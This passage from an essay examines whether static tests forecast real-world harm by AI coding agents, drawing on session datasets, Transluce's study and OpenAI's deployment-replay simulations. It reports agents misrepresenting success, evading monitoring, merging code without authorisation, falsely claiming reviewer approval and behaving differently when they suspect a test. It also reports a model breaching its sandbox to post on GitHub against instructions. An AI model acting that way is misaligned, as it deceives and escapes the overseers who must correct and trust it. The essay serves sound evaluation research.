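Some of the worst sessions may be missing from the data. Entire saves its record along with a commit, so a session is lost if the user abandons everything the agent did, which could easily happen after an agent wrecks someone's work. The sample also excludes private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

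Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. This measures how often a second agent was present, but not how often it changed anything, since a subagent might only search and read files. They give no comparable figures for teammates, scheduled jobs or deployment pipelines. Most of the *p<sub>k</sub>* in the formula are therefore still unknown, even for open-source coding, and the dataset doesn't cover office work or live operations.

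### Why the error could go either way

Some mishaps can't happen in a static environment. For example, no clean-up job can delete orders after the agent reads them and before it writes, and no colleague makes edits that the agent could overwrite. The harm rate from these failures is always zero in a static test, so even ten thousand clean runs would not be evidence that the agent avoids them.

On the other hand, real users watch what agents do. In SWE-chat, users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. A language model assigned the pushback labels, and most complaints were presumably about poor code rather than damage, but users who check the code may also notice damage. Backups also limit losses. Amazon's staff restored Grigorev's database from a snapshot, whereas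 a static test would normally count its deletion as a complete loss.

In the invented example, the agent does harm in 0.95% of tasks, so people and backups would have to prevent more than 47% of that harm for the lasting harm to fall below the static test's 0.5%.

Safeguards may be better at catching some kinds of harm than others. Suppose they prevent 60% of the harm in tasks without a conflict but only 20% in tasks with one, because an overwritten setting produces no error message and its owner believes it was saved. Lasting harm then occurs in 0.58% of all tasks, made up of 0.18% without a conflict and 0.40% with one. The static test's 0.5% would look like a good forecast, but more than two-thirds of the harm would come from conflicts the test never included, so a company that relied on the score would work on the wrong safeguards.

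Agents can also weaken the checks on their work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions from SWE-chat and the company's own use. Severe cases of misrepresenting success appeared in around 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. Some agents merged code into the main branch without authorisation, and some falsely said that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These rates combine sessions with and without outside changes, so they don't give a value for any single term of the formula.

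Tests that add outside changes can mislead in the opposite direction if readers treat their failure rates as forecasts. SWE-Touch schedules a wrong edit in almost every run, as if *p<sub>k</sub>* were 1 for one especially troublesome kind of change. Tan and colleagues call this a "controlled extreme". The seven models tested with both wrong and helpful edits lost an average of 7.2 points with the wrong ones and 0.1 with the helpful ones. If one user edit in ten were wrong and the rest were helpful, the average loss would be about 0.8 points. Even that may be too high for ordinary work, because both kinds of edit changed code the task depended on. The points also measure completed tasks, and many failed tasks do no damage.

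### Replaying real work

Tests may also mispredict mishaps because models can distinguish them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked a model whether records came from tests or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests, including SWE-bench, as tests, but only 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model may behave more carefully when it classifies a task as a test, and adding scripted colleagues to an artificial task wouldn't remove that problem.

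Their alternative is to replay real work with the new model, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. The new model carries out only the final turn of a recorded task. A second model, the tool simulator, replaces the real tools, and a monitor labels any misbehaviour.

The tool simulator can consult the original record and a database of past tool calls with their results. It also has read-only access to network services and can run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. To test the simulator's realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real final turn next to the simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated turn in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would choose it half the time. In the later simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 42%, so the judge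 was right in 58% of cases, slightly better than guessing.

### Can a replay include other people's changes?

A test that gives a new model the real record up to the user's last message can include outside changes that had already happened. The new model's context contains any outdated readings that were in the old model's context. If a colleague had announced an edit ten messages earlier, it also contains that announcement.

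During the final turn, the simulation is much closer to a static test because the code starts from one saved state and nobody else is working on it. The simulator can read the original record, so it could reproduce an outside change that the first agent saw, such as a service going down, but not one that the agent never noticed, because the record would not include it.

A simulator could replay the repair of the online shop's stuck orders with a new model. In the original run, the agent listed 412 orders at 11:50 and ran its script at 12:05. If the script printed an error about missing rows, the simulator might show the new model a similar error. But if the script silently recreated the deleted orders, the record would show 412 successes, and nothing in it would lead the simulator to produce a different result.

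The 42% doesn't settle this, because the judge assessed whether a turn looked real. A turn in which no colleague changes anything looks real, since most turns are like that. The choice of tasks may also matter, because OpenAI replayed only tasks whose code it could recover. A saved repository doesn't contain the state of a live database or cluster, where many of the outside changes in earlier examples happened.

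### How good were the forecasts?

The best-documented check involves ChatGPT conversations rather than coding. Williams and colleagues used simulation to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour over three model releases, and found a strong correlation with the observed rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall. The simulation was better mainly for rates that changed a lot.

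The simulation's largest error involved a chatbot using the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences could matter even more for agents whose every step depends on files and services than for a chatbot.

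For coding, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. A reasonable user wouldn't expect these actions and would strongly object to them. OpenAI then monitored real internal use of the model and saw "increases of similar magnitude". The forecast was therefore correct about the direction and roughly correct about the size, although the system card's text doesn't give a number for either increase. Some of the replayed records came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using, which made the forecast easier than one based only on GPT-5.5.

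The agreement provides little evidence about outside changes in particular. OpenAI used the same kind of monitor on the simulated and the real work, and such a monitor can miss accidental overwrites. If it missed them in both, the forecast would still appear correct. The monitor did catch the deletion of the wrong virtual machines, but in that case the agent had knowingly chosen machines the user hadn't named.

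In the GPT-6 Astra replays, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of tasks with milder flags fell from 19.46% to 13.62%. The judge chose the simulated turn 42.6% of the time, about as often as before. OpenAI doesn't compare this forecast with an observed rate from real use.

Astra's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, doing so in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this check can't detect unstated suspicion.

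### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed so far compared how often the same agents did harm in a static test, in a test with outside changes, and in real use. The table shows what the closest studies cover.

| Study | No outside changes | Outside changes added | Real use | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Touch | Yes | Yes | No | Tasks solved |
| SREGym | Yes, in its quiet version | Yes | No | Correct diagnoses and repairs |
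| SRE-Marathon | No | Yes | No | Failed or slow customer requests |
| OpenAI's replays | Not separated | Not separated | Yes | Flagged misbehaviour |
| Transluce | Not separated | Not separated | Yes | Two kinds of misbehaviour |

The studies that control outside changes don't cover real use, and the studies of real use don't record which tasks had an outside change. Only SRE-Marathon measures damage to anyone outside the test task, and its customers are simulated.

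OpenAI's account of a long-running model comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't include incident rates. During limited internal use, the model did things that existing tests had not revealed. In one case it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post a result on GitHub, although it had been told to post only on Slack. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from such incidents, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This suggests that tests can predict mishaps better when developers build them from real failures. But the main incidents OpenAI describes came from the model's persistence in getting around restrictions, and tests in which colleagues edit files wouldn't have exposed them.

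Sample size is one obstacle to a full comparison. If the true harm rates were 0.5% and 0.95%, as in the invented example, researchers would need about 5,600 tasks in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SWE-Touch ran each model about 600 times per condition in its main test.
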